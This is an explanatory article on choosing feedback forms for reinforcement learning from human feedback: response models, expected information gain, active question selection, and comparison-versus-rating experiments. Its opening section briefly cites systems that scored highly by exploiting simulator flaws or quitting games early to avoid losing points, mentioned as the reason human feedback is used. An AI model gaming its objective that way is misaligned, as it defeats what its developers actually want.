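# Choosing between comparisons, ratings and other forms of human feedback

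## What human feedback is for and the forms it takes

In machine learning, human feedback is what people tell developers about how well a system behaves, or how it should behave, so that the developers can train or test it. Developers use it when they cannot write the goal down. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has a program that checks whether an explanation is clear or whether a robot hands over a knife comfortably. Hand-written substitutes for such goals tend to go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists systems that scored highly by exploiting flaws in a simulator, or by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. The usual remedy is to have people judge examples of the behaviour and to fit the goal to their judgements. Training the system by trial and error against that fitted goal is called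 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Whoever collects human feedback has to decide on its form, which is the kind of judgment people are asked to give. A choice between two responses and a score out of ten take different amounts of time, are prone to different errors and provide different information.

### From one click to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and it produces two answers. Answer A explains in two sentences that the starch in bread recrystallises, and that this happens fastest a little above freezing. Answer B is longer and friendlier and includes a storage tip, but it attributes the staling to dry fridge air, which is at best a minor cause.

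A labeller, the person who answers the developers' questions, reads both and clicks on A. The developers store the question, the two answers and the click. Once they have thousands of these records, they train a reward model, a program that takes a question and an answer and outputs one number, higher for answers that labellers would probably like better. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a score. The chatbot then writes new answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, since it could otherwise drift towards text that scores well but reads badly. This process saves labour because no labeller has to read the new answers.

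OpenAI's InstructGPT project made this recipe standard for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who labelled the data. The model first learned to imitate example answers, using about 13,000 prompts. A reward model then learned from rankings of the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used about 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Recipes have grown since then. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Tülu 3, an open model whose developers trained it with about a million preference pairs and then on problems that a program can mark.

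Developers also use the same questions to test models. Ouyang's team had labellers compare each model's answers with a baseline and score them from 1 to 7.

### Turning an unreliable click into a number

Labellers disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers from the training team agreed 72.6% of the time. A click on A is therefore fairly weak evidence about the two answers. To weigh it, developers need a response model, which is a formula for the probability of each possible reply, given what the labeller values.

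For comparisons nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts, it can estimate players' ability from the results of their games, on the assumption that ability is fixed while any single game is partly luck. Write s(A) and s(B) for the values that the labeller places on the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [s(A) − s(B)]))

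Here β is the rationality coefficient, which describes how consistently the labeller picks the better option. If s(A) is 1.5, s(B) is 0.5 and β is 1, the labeller picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. With β at 3 the probability rises to about 0.95, and with β at 0 it is 0.5, which means the labeller chooses at random.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores from the clicks. The developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. Each click adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability. With the scores above, a click on A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a click on B adds 1.31. The larger penalty pushes the two scores towards or past each other.

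The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. This means that no number of comparisons between A and B can show whether both answers are excellent or both are useless. Ouyang's team had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting all scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero. Ratings do give some information about how good the answers are overall.

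A single set of best-fitting scores also doesn't show how unsure the developers should be. They can instead keep several hypotheses about what the labeller values and update them after each reply. For example, they might start with two hypotheses, each with a probability of one half. Under "accuracy matters most", A is worth 2 points more than B, and under "friendliness matters most", A is worth 1 point less. With β at 1, the probability of a click on A is 0.88 under the accuracy hypothesis and 0.27 under the friendliness hypothesis. If the labeller clicks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the accuracy hypothesis to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), about 77%. Real systems spread the probability over a continuous range of hypotheses or, as Kaufmann's survey describes, train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

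### What the labeller sees and may answer

The same bread question can go to a labeller in at least nine forms.

| Form | What the labeller sees | What the labeller may answer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Two answers | Which is better, sometimes with a tie allowed | "A" |
| Comparison with strength | Two answers | Which is better, and by how much | "A, slightly" |
| Rating | One answer | A score on a fixed scale | "A gets 4 out of 5" |
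| Approval | One answer | Yes or no | Thumbs up for A |
| Selection | A list of answers | The best or worst item, or the best few | "C is the best of these five" |
| Ranking | A list of answers | The whole list in order | "C, A, E, B, D" |
| Correction | One flawed answer | An improved version of it | B with the line about dry air rewritten |
| Demonstration | The question alone | A good answer, written from scratch | The labeller's own explanation |
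| Comment on features | Usually one or more answers | A statement about some property | "Friendly is fine, but the cause is wrong" |

Small design choices change what these replies mean. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers usually count "equally good" as half a vote for each side, but drop the record when someone answers "I can't compare these". Strength of preference can also be collected in several ways. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a slider from −1 to 1, and a scheme in which people sort items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then state how far apart the tiers are.

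A rating can cover overall quality or one property at a time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes data with five separate five-point scores per answer, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Answer B might get a 5 for coherence and a 2 for correctness, a difference that isn't recorded when the rater only picks answer A.

Yannick Metz and co-authors have done the most to put the forms in order. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, built software that collects five forms through one interface and stores them in a common format. For the larger scheme in Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, the team surveyed 141 papers and arrived at nine dimensions. Four of them do most of the work of telling the rows of the table apart:

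- whether the reply is relative, like a comparison, or absolute, like a rating
- whether it concerns behaviour that the labeller observed, or something hypothetical, like a demonstration
- whether it is about a whole instance, a feature, or the circumstances of the labelling itself
- how many replies are possible, from two for a thumbs up or down to practically unlimited for a written answer

The other five describe the circumstances: the person's intent, whether the expression is deliberate (an involuntary grimace also counts as feedback), whether the person volunteered it, how long a stretch of behaviour it covers, and whether it is the only source of training signal. Whether feedback is volunteered matters for chatbots, because a user who presses thumbs down unprompted is probably quite annoyed, while a paid labeller has to press either thumbs up or thumbs down.

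The 2024 framework also lists seven qualities of good feedback: expressiveness, ease, definiteness, independence from context, precision, lack of bias, and informativeness. These qualities conflict with each other. For example, a demonstration lets a person express nearly anything, but it takes effort, and two people asked for one will write different things.

Developers can train one reward model on all these forms if they translate each into something the model can learn to predict. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did so for six forms in simulated walking, manipulation and driving tasks, using computer-generated feedback in place of a human labeller's. They trained the model to predict ratings and feature descriptions directly as numbers, and used the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons. They treated a correction as a comparison in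 which the corrected behaviour beats the original, and a demonstration as one in which the demonstrated behaviour beats random behaviour. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) instead treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, so a thumbs up for A means roughly that A beats an answer the labeller would only just accept. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general version of this approach, treating every form of feedback, even switching a robot off, as a choice that reveals what the person values.

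### Four meanings of "more informative"

Papers often call one form of feedback more informative than another. They can mean at least four things by it:

- Bits per answer: how much one reply reduces uncertainty about what the labeller values. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The average reduction to expect before asking is the expected information gain.
- Bits per second of labour: the same quantity divided by the time the reply takes, also called the information rate. Money can replace time.
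- Accuracy of the reward model: how often it correctly predicts judgements that were not in its training data.
- Quality of the final system: how often people prefer the trained chatbot's answers, or how well the trained robot does its job.

The best form of feedback can depend on the measure used. In a hypothetical case where a comparison yields 0.3 bits and takes 30 seconds, and a thumbs up or down yields 0.2 bits and takes 10 seconds, the comparison gives more information per answer, but the thumbs up or down gives twice as much per second. Researchers also disagree about which form is easier to give. Kaufmann's survey describes comparisons as generally easier to supply than ratings, while Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, write that ratings can be cheaper and easier.

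Feedback can also be informative about the wrong thing. Goldberger and Rudi study how to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, using thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings and comparisons. Unlike a comparison, a thumbs up carries some information about the pool's average quality. Learning that average reduces uncertainty about every item but doesn't change their order. A selection rule that rewards any reduction in uncertainty will therefore favour ratings without getting better at finding the top items, a mistake Goldberger and Rudi say they initially made. The average is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether any of the models is good enough to release.

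Human data also show that the value of each form of feedback depends on what is being predicted. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyses HelpSteer3, a data set in which labellers gave a choice, a score and written comments on the same pairs of answers. The choice alone held most of the information needed to recover the majority's choice, and scores and comments added only a little. This test favours the choice, because the majority vote is made up of such choices. When the target was how strongly the labeller preferred one answer, comments added about 0.89 bits of information beyond the choice. Shuffling the comments among labellers reduced that gain to roughly zero.

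An accurate reward model does not guarantee a good final system. Developers fit the reward model to judgements of existing behaviour and then use it to train new behaviour, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to poor results. InstructGPT reports figures for both reward model accuracy and preference for the finished model, and neither could have been worked out from the other. In a test that split the labellers into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers whose judgements they were trained on and 69.6% of the preferences of other labellers. Labellers preferred the largest finished model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

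### Choosing the form before, after or during collection

Developers can pick one form in advance, pick it after a pilot, or let the system pick at each step.

Choosing the form of feedback in advance is simplest, because each stage then needs only one interface, one set of instructions and one response model. The InstructGPT team did this, collecting demonstrations for the first stage and rankings for the next. Designers then base the choice on general knowledge of the task and the people giving feedback, or on habit.

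A pilot replaces some of that guesswork by measuring how long each form takes these labellers on this material and how consistent they are. These measurements can go out of date, however. The RLHF-Blender paper says that the quality of feedback may depend on the stage of training, as well as on the form, the task, the labeller's knowledge and the effort required. Early on, one of the chatbot's two answers about bread may be plainly wrong. Some months later, both may be right and differ only in tone, so a form that worked well on the early pairs may do badly on the later ones.

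A system that chooses the form of feedback at each step can adapt to such changes. In Goldberger and Rudi's method, ratings first separate promising items from hopeless ones, and comparisons gradually take over to order those near the top. However, the system needs a response model and a cost for each available form. If it overestimates how reliable a labeller's ratings are, it will keep collecting ratings.

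## Calculating how much an answer is expected to teach

A system that picks the form of feedback at each step must estimate, before asking, how much it would learn from each possible question. This requires a response model that places all the forms on one scale of value, and a way to convert the model's probabilities into bits of expected information.

### Every answer as a choice

Jeon and colleagues' general response model, reward-rational choice, treats any reply as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. For example, a person who switches off a robot has chosen between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Pressing it stands for whatever the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, while leaving it alone stands for the movement the robot had planned. The button press is therefore evidence that the person would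 rather have the robot stand still than carry on, although nobody showed them two behaviours to compare.

Write C for the set of options, g(c) for the behaviour that option c stands for, and s for value, as before. The probability of choosing c then follows the Boltzmann formula:

P(c) = exp(β × s(g(c))) / [sum of exp(β × s(g(c′))) over every option c′ in C]

With two options, the Boltzmann formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Jeon's team also gives a reason for its exponential shape. If we know only how far a labeller's choices fall short of the best option on average, the formula gives the distribution that matches this shortfall without further assumptions. Each shortfall corresponds to one value of β. If two options are worth 1 and 0, a β of 1 gives an average shortfall of 0.27, and a β of 3 gives 0.05.

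| Form | Options | What an option stands for | Probability of the reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of A and B | A or B | The chosen item | P(A) = exp(βs(A)) / [exp(βs(A)) + exp(βs(B))] |
| Approval of A | Yes or no | Yes: A. No: E, the behaviour the labeller expected | P(yes) = exp(βs(A)) / [exp(βs(A)) + exp(βs(E))] |
| Correction of A to A′ | Every change the labeller could have made | A with that change | exp(βs(A′)) / [sum of exp(βs(x)) over all changed versions x] |
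| Demonstration D | Every possible behaviour | That behaviour | exp(βs(D)) / [sum of exp(βs(x)) over all behaviours x] |
| Rating of A | Every score on the scale | A, whatever the score | The same for every score |

The formula in the last row doesn't work for ratings. Metz and colleagues wrote ratings into the formalism this way, with every score from 1 to 10 standing for the same item on the screen. All the exponentials are then equal, so each score has probability 1/10 however good the item is, and a rating carries no information. In their experiments they instead fitted the scores directly by squared error, which assumes that a score is the true value plus normally distributed noise, with equal steps between neighbouring scores. Another standard solution in statistics is the ordered logit model, which represents a five-point scale with four thresholds. The probability of a score of at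 least k is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [s(A) − t_k])), where t_k is the threshold for that score. Approval is the special case with a single threshold.

Approval fits better, but the expected behaviour E can't be observed. Jeon's team included E because studies had found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly say that absolute feedback usually depends on the current system as an implicit baseline. So when a chatbot improves and its labellers come to expect more, an answer that got a thumbs up in March may get a thumbs down in June.

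The sum in the denominator is a problem for corrections and demonstrations because nobody can list every text a labeller might have written, and nobody observed which ones the labeller considered. A short demonstration from a hurried labeller is evidence against long answers only if the labeller could have written a long one. Treating a correction as a plain comparison avoids the sum but ignores that the labeller chose this improvement over all the others. Demonstrations in an unpredictable environment need a further change, because a person can't choose a whole course of events in advance. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) therefore model a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time, and multiply their probabilities.

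### From probabilities to bits

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A coin that lands heads 73% of the time has an entropy of 0.84 bits.

Write θ for a hypothesis about what the labeller values, y for the reply, and H for entropy. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy of the hypotheses now, minus their average entropy after the reply:

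EIG = H[θ] − average over y of H[θ | y]

This definition, which goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, is awkward to compute, since it requires a fresh set of updated probabilities for each possible reply to each candidate question. Bayes' rule offers a way round. It can be written as

P(θ | y) / P(θ) = P(y | θ) / P(y)

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over all pairs of hypothesis and reply, weighting each pair by its probability. The left side becomes the expected drop in uncertainty about θ, which is the EIG. The right side becomes a difference between two entropies of the reply:

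EIG = H[y] − average over θ of H[y | θ]

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, chose questions using this second version, which needs only the current probabilities. The entropy of a two-way reply can be calculated in one line. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the labeller will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the labeller's values, so asking can remove only the difference between the two terms.

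To choose a form, the system computes the expected information gain (EIG) of every available question in every available form and asks the one with the highest EIG. Jeon and co-authors applied this method to demonstrations and comparisons in a small simulation, where the system chose demonstrations early and comparisons later.

### Unpredictable answers that teach nothing

The second term is needed because the question whose reply is hardest to predict may teach the system nothing. Suppose the system shows the labeller two identical answers and asks which is better. The labeller can only pick at random, so H[y] is 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two possible replies. But the pick would be just as random under every hypothesis, so the average of H[y | θ] is also 1 bit and the gain is zero.

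Volume removal, once a popular way for robots to choose comparisons, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most hypotheses. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score under this method. Volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the best question tended to stop at a lower-scoring one. Near-identical options are a more realistic danger. If a robot knows only that its user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, asking about 4.9 versus 5.1 splits the range in half, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

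Choosing questions by information gain avoids those that are hard to answer, without a separate rule favouring easy ones. Information gain is highest when the system can't predict the answer but the labeller can easily give it. In Bıyık's simulations, this method led to faster learning than volume removal, and people who tried both with a Fetch robot found the information gain questions easier.

### An example by hand

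Suppose there are two items, A and B, and two equally likely hypotheses about how the labeller values them. Under the first, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0; under the second, the values are reversed. The uncertainty is 1 bit, so no question can yield more than 1 bit of information.

In a comparison at β = 1, the labeller picks A with probability 0.731 under the first hypothesis and 0.269 under the second. The average of these probabilities is 0.5, so the predicted reply has an entropy of 1 bit. Under either hypothesis alone, the reply has an entropy of 0.840 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.840 = 0.160 bits. The original definition gives the same result, because a click on A raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 73.1%, which lowers the entropy of the hypotheses from 1 bit to 0.840 bits.

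Asking only whether the rater approves of A, with a threshold of 0.5, yields less information. The probability of a yes is 0.622 under the first hypothesis and 0.378 under the second. Each has an entropy of 0.956 bits, so the gain is only 0.044 bits. The comparison does better because the hypotheses place A one point above or below B, but only half a point above or below the threshold. When differences are small, information grows with their square, so half the distance yields about a quarter of the bits.

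A finer rating scale helps less than one might expect. Under an ordered logit model with thresholds at −1, 0, 1 and 2, a five-point rating of A yields 0.055 bits of information.

Suppose that a comparison takes 8 seconds and an approval 2.

| Form | Seconds | Bits at β = 1 | Bits per second at β = 1 | Bits at β = 3 | Bits per second at β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | 8 | 0.160 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.091 |
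| Approval of A | 2 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.31 | 0.157 |

At β = 1, comparisons and approvals yield nearly the same amount of information per second. With a more consistent labeller, approvals yield more, because the information from a comparison is approaching its maximum of 1 bit while the information from an approval can still increase. But β can differ between the two forms. If this labeller had a β of 3 for comparisons and 1 for approvals, the comparison would yield about four times as much information per second.

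Bıyık's team subtracts time instead of dividing by it, which requires choosing how many bits to deduct for each second. At 0.01 bits per second, the comparison at β = 1 scores 0.160 − 0.080 = 0.080 and the approval question scores 0.044 − 0.020 = 0.024, so the system chooses the comparison even though approval yields slightly more bits per second. Division makes sense when the developers have a fixed number of labelling hours, while subtraction makes sense when they could stop at any time. Subtraction also gives them a stopping rule, which is to quit once even the best question scores below zero. At 0.025 bits per second, neither question in the example is worth asking.

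### Looking one question ahead

The usual procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without accounting for what might follow. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is not optimal in general, because one question can change how much later ones reveal.

In the example, four approvals of A fit into the 8 seconds that one comparison takes. Multiplying the one-step gain by four gives 0.175 bits, more than the comparison's 0.160. But later approvals partly repeat earlier ones, so the exact total for four independent replies is only 0.160 bits, which removes approval's small advantage per second.

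A greedy rule can also miss questions whose answers become useful only later. Suppose it is unknown whether the labeller is lenient, with a threshold of −0.5, or strict, with a threshold of 1.5. An approval of A at β = 1 yields 0.028 bits about which item is better. If the threshold were known, it would yield 0.035 bits. A greedy rule that counts only information about which item is better would never select a question that reveals only the labeller's strictness, even though the answer would make the next approval a quarter more informative.

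It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of questions and ignoring sampling error, greedy selection gathers at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence if greedy selection can ask about three times as many questions. Their guarantee covers information about everything the replies depend on, including strictness, so it doesn't rule out the case just described. The alternative is to train a neural network in advance to choose questions that maximise the total gain over the sequence. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks have noticeably outperformed greedy selection in experiments, and *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) uses the same objective. But training these networks relies on simulated replies, so they depend on the response model at least as much as greedy selection does.

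### When the response model is wrong

Expected information gain is an average over the replies that the response model predicts. *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark for automated experiments, uses it as a measure, with the caveat that the assumed distribution of outcomes is generally not the true one. The benchmark avoids this problem by generating its data from known models, which isn't possible with human labellers.

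Suppose the labeller in the example has a β of 1 but the system assumes 3, and so expects to gain 0.72 bits from a comparison. After the click, it gives 95% probability to the hypothesis that the click favours, but that hypothesis is wrong 27% of the time. If we score the system by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true hypothesis, it ends up on average 0.23 bits worse off than if it had not asked. If it instead assumes 1 when the true β is 3, it still gains 0.48 of the available 0.72 bits. Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks, where overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it.

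Active selection can make a model's errors worse, because the faulty model also determines which data the system collects. Rainforth's review describes systems that kept asking nearly identical questions. In a simple example, a system assumes a straight-line relationship, so the most informative measurements under its model always lie at the extremes of the range. If the true relationship is curved, the system never measures the middle, where the data could reveal the curve.

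### Bits that change nothing

Even with a perfect response model, some information is useless. In the example of the labeller who may be lenient or strict, an approval of A yields 0.179 bits in total, more than the comparison's 0.160, but only 0.028 of those bits concern which item is better. The rest concern how strict the labeller is. A system that counts them all will therefore choose approval even before considering cost. Goldberger and Rudi made a version of this mistake with the average quality of a pool. Houlsby and colleagues avoid it by separating the quantities of interest from the nuisance ones and averaging over the nuisance ones before computing the two entropies.

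The same applies to values that never affect what the system does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food and can ask a person to rate each item. Four items sit on a grid with walls, and the robot has only four moves. Only two routes could turn out to be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn all values equally well asks four questions instead of two.

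Their algorithm generalises this. It draws plausible sets of values from the current probabilities and finds a good policy, meaning a rule for how to act, for each set. It then picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and chooses the question that would reveal most about that difference. Learning the difference is more useful than learning which policy is best, since there is little point in separating two policies that are almost equally good. The drawback is the computation required, because each candidate policy must be trained separately.

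### Approximating the gain for large models

The calculation can be done by hand for two hypotheses, but a neural reward model has millions or billions of parameters, so the usual substitute is a sample of plausible reward models. For a comparison, each model in the sample predicts the probability that the labeller will pick A. The estimated information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If four models predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.55 and the estimated gain is 0.29 bits. If all four predict 0.55, the system is just as unsure which response the labeller will pick, but the estimated gain is zero.

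The sample can come from an ensemble of separately trained reward models or from dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network each time it makes a prediction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by leaving one large language model frozen and training only a set of small scoring networks on top of it. It uses the spread of their scores as the measure of uncertainty. This spread can be wide even when the information gain from a comparison would be small. For example, the small networks may all score A one point above B but differ widely in how high they score both answers.

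Like volume removal, a common shortcut can favour near-ties. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common uncertainty-based rule picks the pair for which the ensemble's predicted winners vary most. If one model gives option A a 0.51 probability of winning and another gives it 0.49, they predict different winners, so the rule treats them as disagreeing as much as two models can. But the expected information gain from comparing that pair is only about 0.0003 bits.

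Forms with many possible replies, such as written corrections and demonstrations, are harder to assess because the system can't go through every reply and has to simulate some instead. It draws a hypothesis about the labeller's values, generates a reply that a labeller with those values might give, and divides the probability of that reply under the hypothesis by its average probability under many other sampled hypotheses. The estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio, and the method is called nested Monte Carlo. Halving the estimate's typical error takes about eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average. The estimate is also too high on average when the inner sample is small, which could lead the system to choose open-ended forms too often. Rainforth and co-authors describe newer methods that remove this bias, or that replace the inner average with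 a learned approximation.

All this computation is worthwhile only if it works better than picking questions at random, which takes almost no computation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random choice with a two-stage selection rule on the same budget, using modern language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The rule first selects pairs about which the chatbot is uncertain, then filters them by the gap in estimated reward. The paper finds that random choice is hard to beat, probably because a strong pretrained model already produces varied and relevant candidate answers, so a random pair is often a reasonably good question.

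## When comparing beats scoring

One argument for always collecting scores is that they seem to carry more information than comparisons. Someone who gives answer A 7 out of 10 and answer B 4 has also said that A is better, and by how much. Developers can work out comparisons from scores afterwards, but they can't recover two scores from a comparison. The argument is supported by the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which says that no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever the data describe.

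The theorem covers only comparisons that a computer derives from scores. A person's comparison is a separate measurement with its own errors. People can often see which of two suitcases is bigger, even if they would be terrible at guessing the volume of each in litres. Asking only for the comparison would waste information if people compared things by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting, but if they compare in some more accurate way, the comparison may be more informative than both scores together. Adding detail to a comparison may not help either. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that plain comparisons can recover a ranking better than comparisons that also record how strong the preference is.

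### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the argument on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments. They ran seven experiments with 100 people in each, and randomly assigned each person to a scoring or comparison version of the task. In one experiment, scorers typed the distance in miles between each of 16 pairs of American cities, while comparers saw two pairs at a time and picked the pair that was farther apart.

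To measure both versions the same way, the team converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive questions had received the higher score. They counted a tie as half an error. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those tasks the "error" is how often people's answers contradicted each other.

The results exist in two versions. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports the same seven experiments with different figures for most of the tasks. The 2016 journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, keeps the new figures.

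| Task | Error in 2014, comparing / scoring | Error as revised, comparing / scoring | Median time as revised, comparing / scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
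| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparisons had the lower error in all seven tasks. In the revised figures, they have the lower error in six, and scores are slightly better for taglines. The most striking result, a 29-point gap for distances, has shrunk to 3 points. Two of the reported times also changed, from 305 seconds to 144 for scoring the distances and from 144 to 316 for comparing the paragraphs. The later papers don't explain the new numbers.

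The clearest surviving advantages of comparison are for circles and piano notes, which people can perceive but rarely measure. Most people have no practice stating a pitch as a frequency, but they are used to giving ages in years, and the gap for ages is only 4 points. This pattern is plausible, but seven tasks are too few to establish it.

### How many answers the times cover

People who compared items finished every task sooner than people who scored them, taking 44% to 73% as long by the revised figures. But these times cover the whole task, in which the comparison version grouped the questions into pairs, and Shah and colleagues don't say how many pairs each person saw.

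If each of the 16 distances appeared in just one pair, comparers gave eight answers and scorers gave sixteen. A single comparison then took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a single score across the seven tasks, so nearly all the time saved came from asking for fewer answers. If the pairs overlapped and comparers gave as many answers as scorers, a comparison took about half as long as a score. The papers contain hints of both. The pairs of photographs did not link all ten people into one ranking, which fits five separate pairs. In the distance, spelling and piano-note tasks, the pairs did link all the items, so either the pairs overlapped or different people saw different pairs.

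### From single answers to estimates

Developers pool many answers to estimate how good each item is, so the error in those estimates matters as well as the error per answer. For those three tasks, Shah and colleagues drew five people at random from each group, estimated a value for every item from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. For the comparisons they used the Thurstone model, which works like the Bradley–Terry model but assumes normally distributed noise. They rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1. The last column below shows the rank correlation they reported, converted to the share of pairs in the right order.

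| Task | Average squared error, comparing / scoring | Pairs in the right order, comparing / scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 / 0.350 | 64% / 56% |
| Distances | 0.168 / 0.330 | 77% / 54% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 / 0.508 | 76% / 65% |

In the spelling task, scores had lower squared error, while comparisons put the items in a more accurate order. Squared error also depends on the spacing between items, which a scorer states directly but comparisons reveal only through how often people disagree. The difference in squared error was only 0.008, though, and the error varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for scores.

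Most of these estimates are also poor. If the true values were evenly spaced, estimating every item as average would give a squared error of about 0.4, and only the comparisons of distances do much better than that. This is partly because the rescaling stretches even uninformative estimates over the full range.

On the distance task, five scorers' pooled answers put only 54% of pairs in the right order. That fits the 46% error rate published in 2014 but is hard to reconcile with the revised rate of 20%, since pooling several people's answers shouldn't make the order worse. The difference seems too large to be explained by the error rate covering only consecutive questions while the ranking covers all pairs. The revised papers changed the error rate but not the pooled estimates, so this task is weak evidence for either comparing or scoring.

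### Equal rates of learning

Shah's team also proved a theorem about which form wins as a project grows. Suppose there are d items and n answers. Write σc² for the variance of the noise in a score and σo² for the variance of the noise in a comparison. If labellers score every item equally often, the average squared error per item is

d × σc² / n

If they instead compare every pair equally often, and n is large, the smallest error that any method can guarantee lies between

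0.0008 × κ × d × σo² / n and (5 / κ²) × d × σo² / n

Here κ depends on how widely the items' values are spread relative to the noise. It is at most 1/4 and falls towards zero as the spread grows.

Both errors therefore halve when the number of answers doubles, and double when the number of items doubles. This isn't obvious, because a comparison yields at most one bit while a score can take a hundred values. So a developer who finds comparisons better in a large project needn't worry that scores will do better in an even larger one. The choice depends on the two noise levels and the spread of the values.

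The theorem doesn't give a usable threshold. Even with κ at 1/4, the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one, and the theorem guarantees that comparisons will beat scores only if their noise variance is less than 1/80 of the scores' noise variance. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower limits in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, but a direct calculation for a specific case is more useful to someone planning a study.

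### A break-even rule

In the Thurstone model, a labeller comparing two items whose values differ by a small amount δ prefers the better one with probability Φ(δ/σo), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. (For close pairs, a β of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to a σo of about 1.6.) Fisher information measures how precisely δ can be estimated from the labeller's answers. With many independent answers, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by their total Fisher information. For a single answer with two options, coded as 0 or 1, the Fisher information is the squared slope of the probability curve divided by the variance of the answer.

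Near a tie the slope is 1/(σo√(2π)) and the variance of the reply is 1/4. One comparison therefore carries this much information about δ:

[1/(2πσo²)] / (1/4) = 2/(πσo²)

The alternative is to score both items and subtract. The noise in the two scores adds up to a variance of 2σc², so the pair of scores carries 1/(2σc²). If one comparison takes as long as the two scores together, the comparison wins when

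2/(πσo²) > 1/(2σc²), that is, when σo² < (4/π) × σc² ≈ 1.27σc²

This also quantifies the argument from sorting. If people did compare by silently scoring and subtracting, σo² would be 2σc², and the comparison would carry only 64% as much information as the two scores. The other 36% is lost because the comparison discards the size of the difference. Comparisons have to make up for this loss by being less noisy or quicker. A lower error rate than sorted scores shows only that σo² is below 2σc², as the 2016 journal version points out. When σo² is between 1.27σc² and 2σc², comparisons are more accurate but give less information in the same amount of time.

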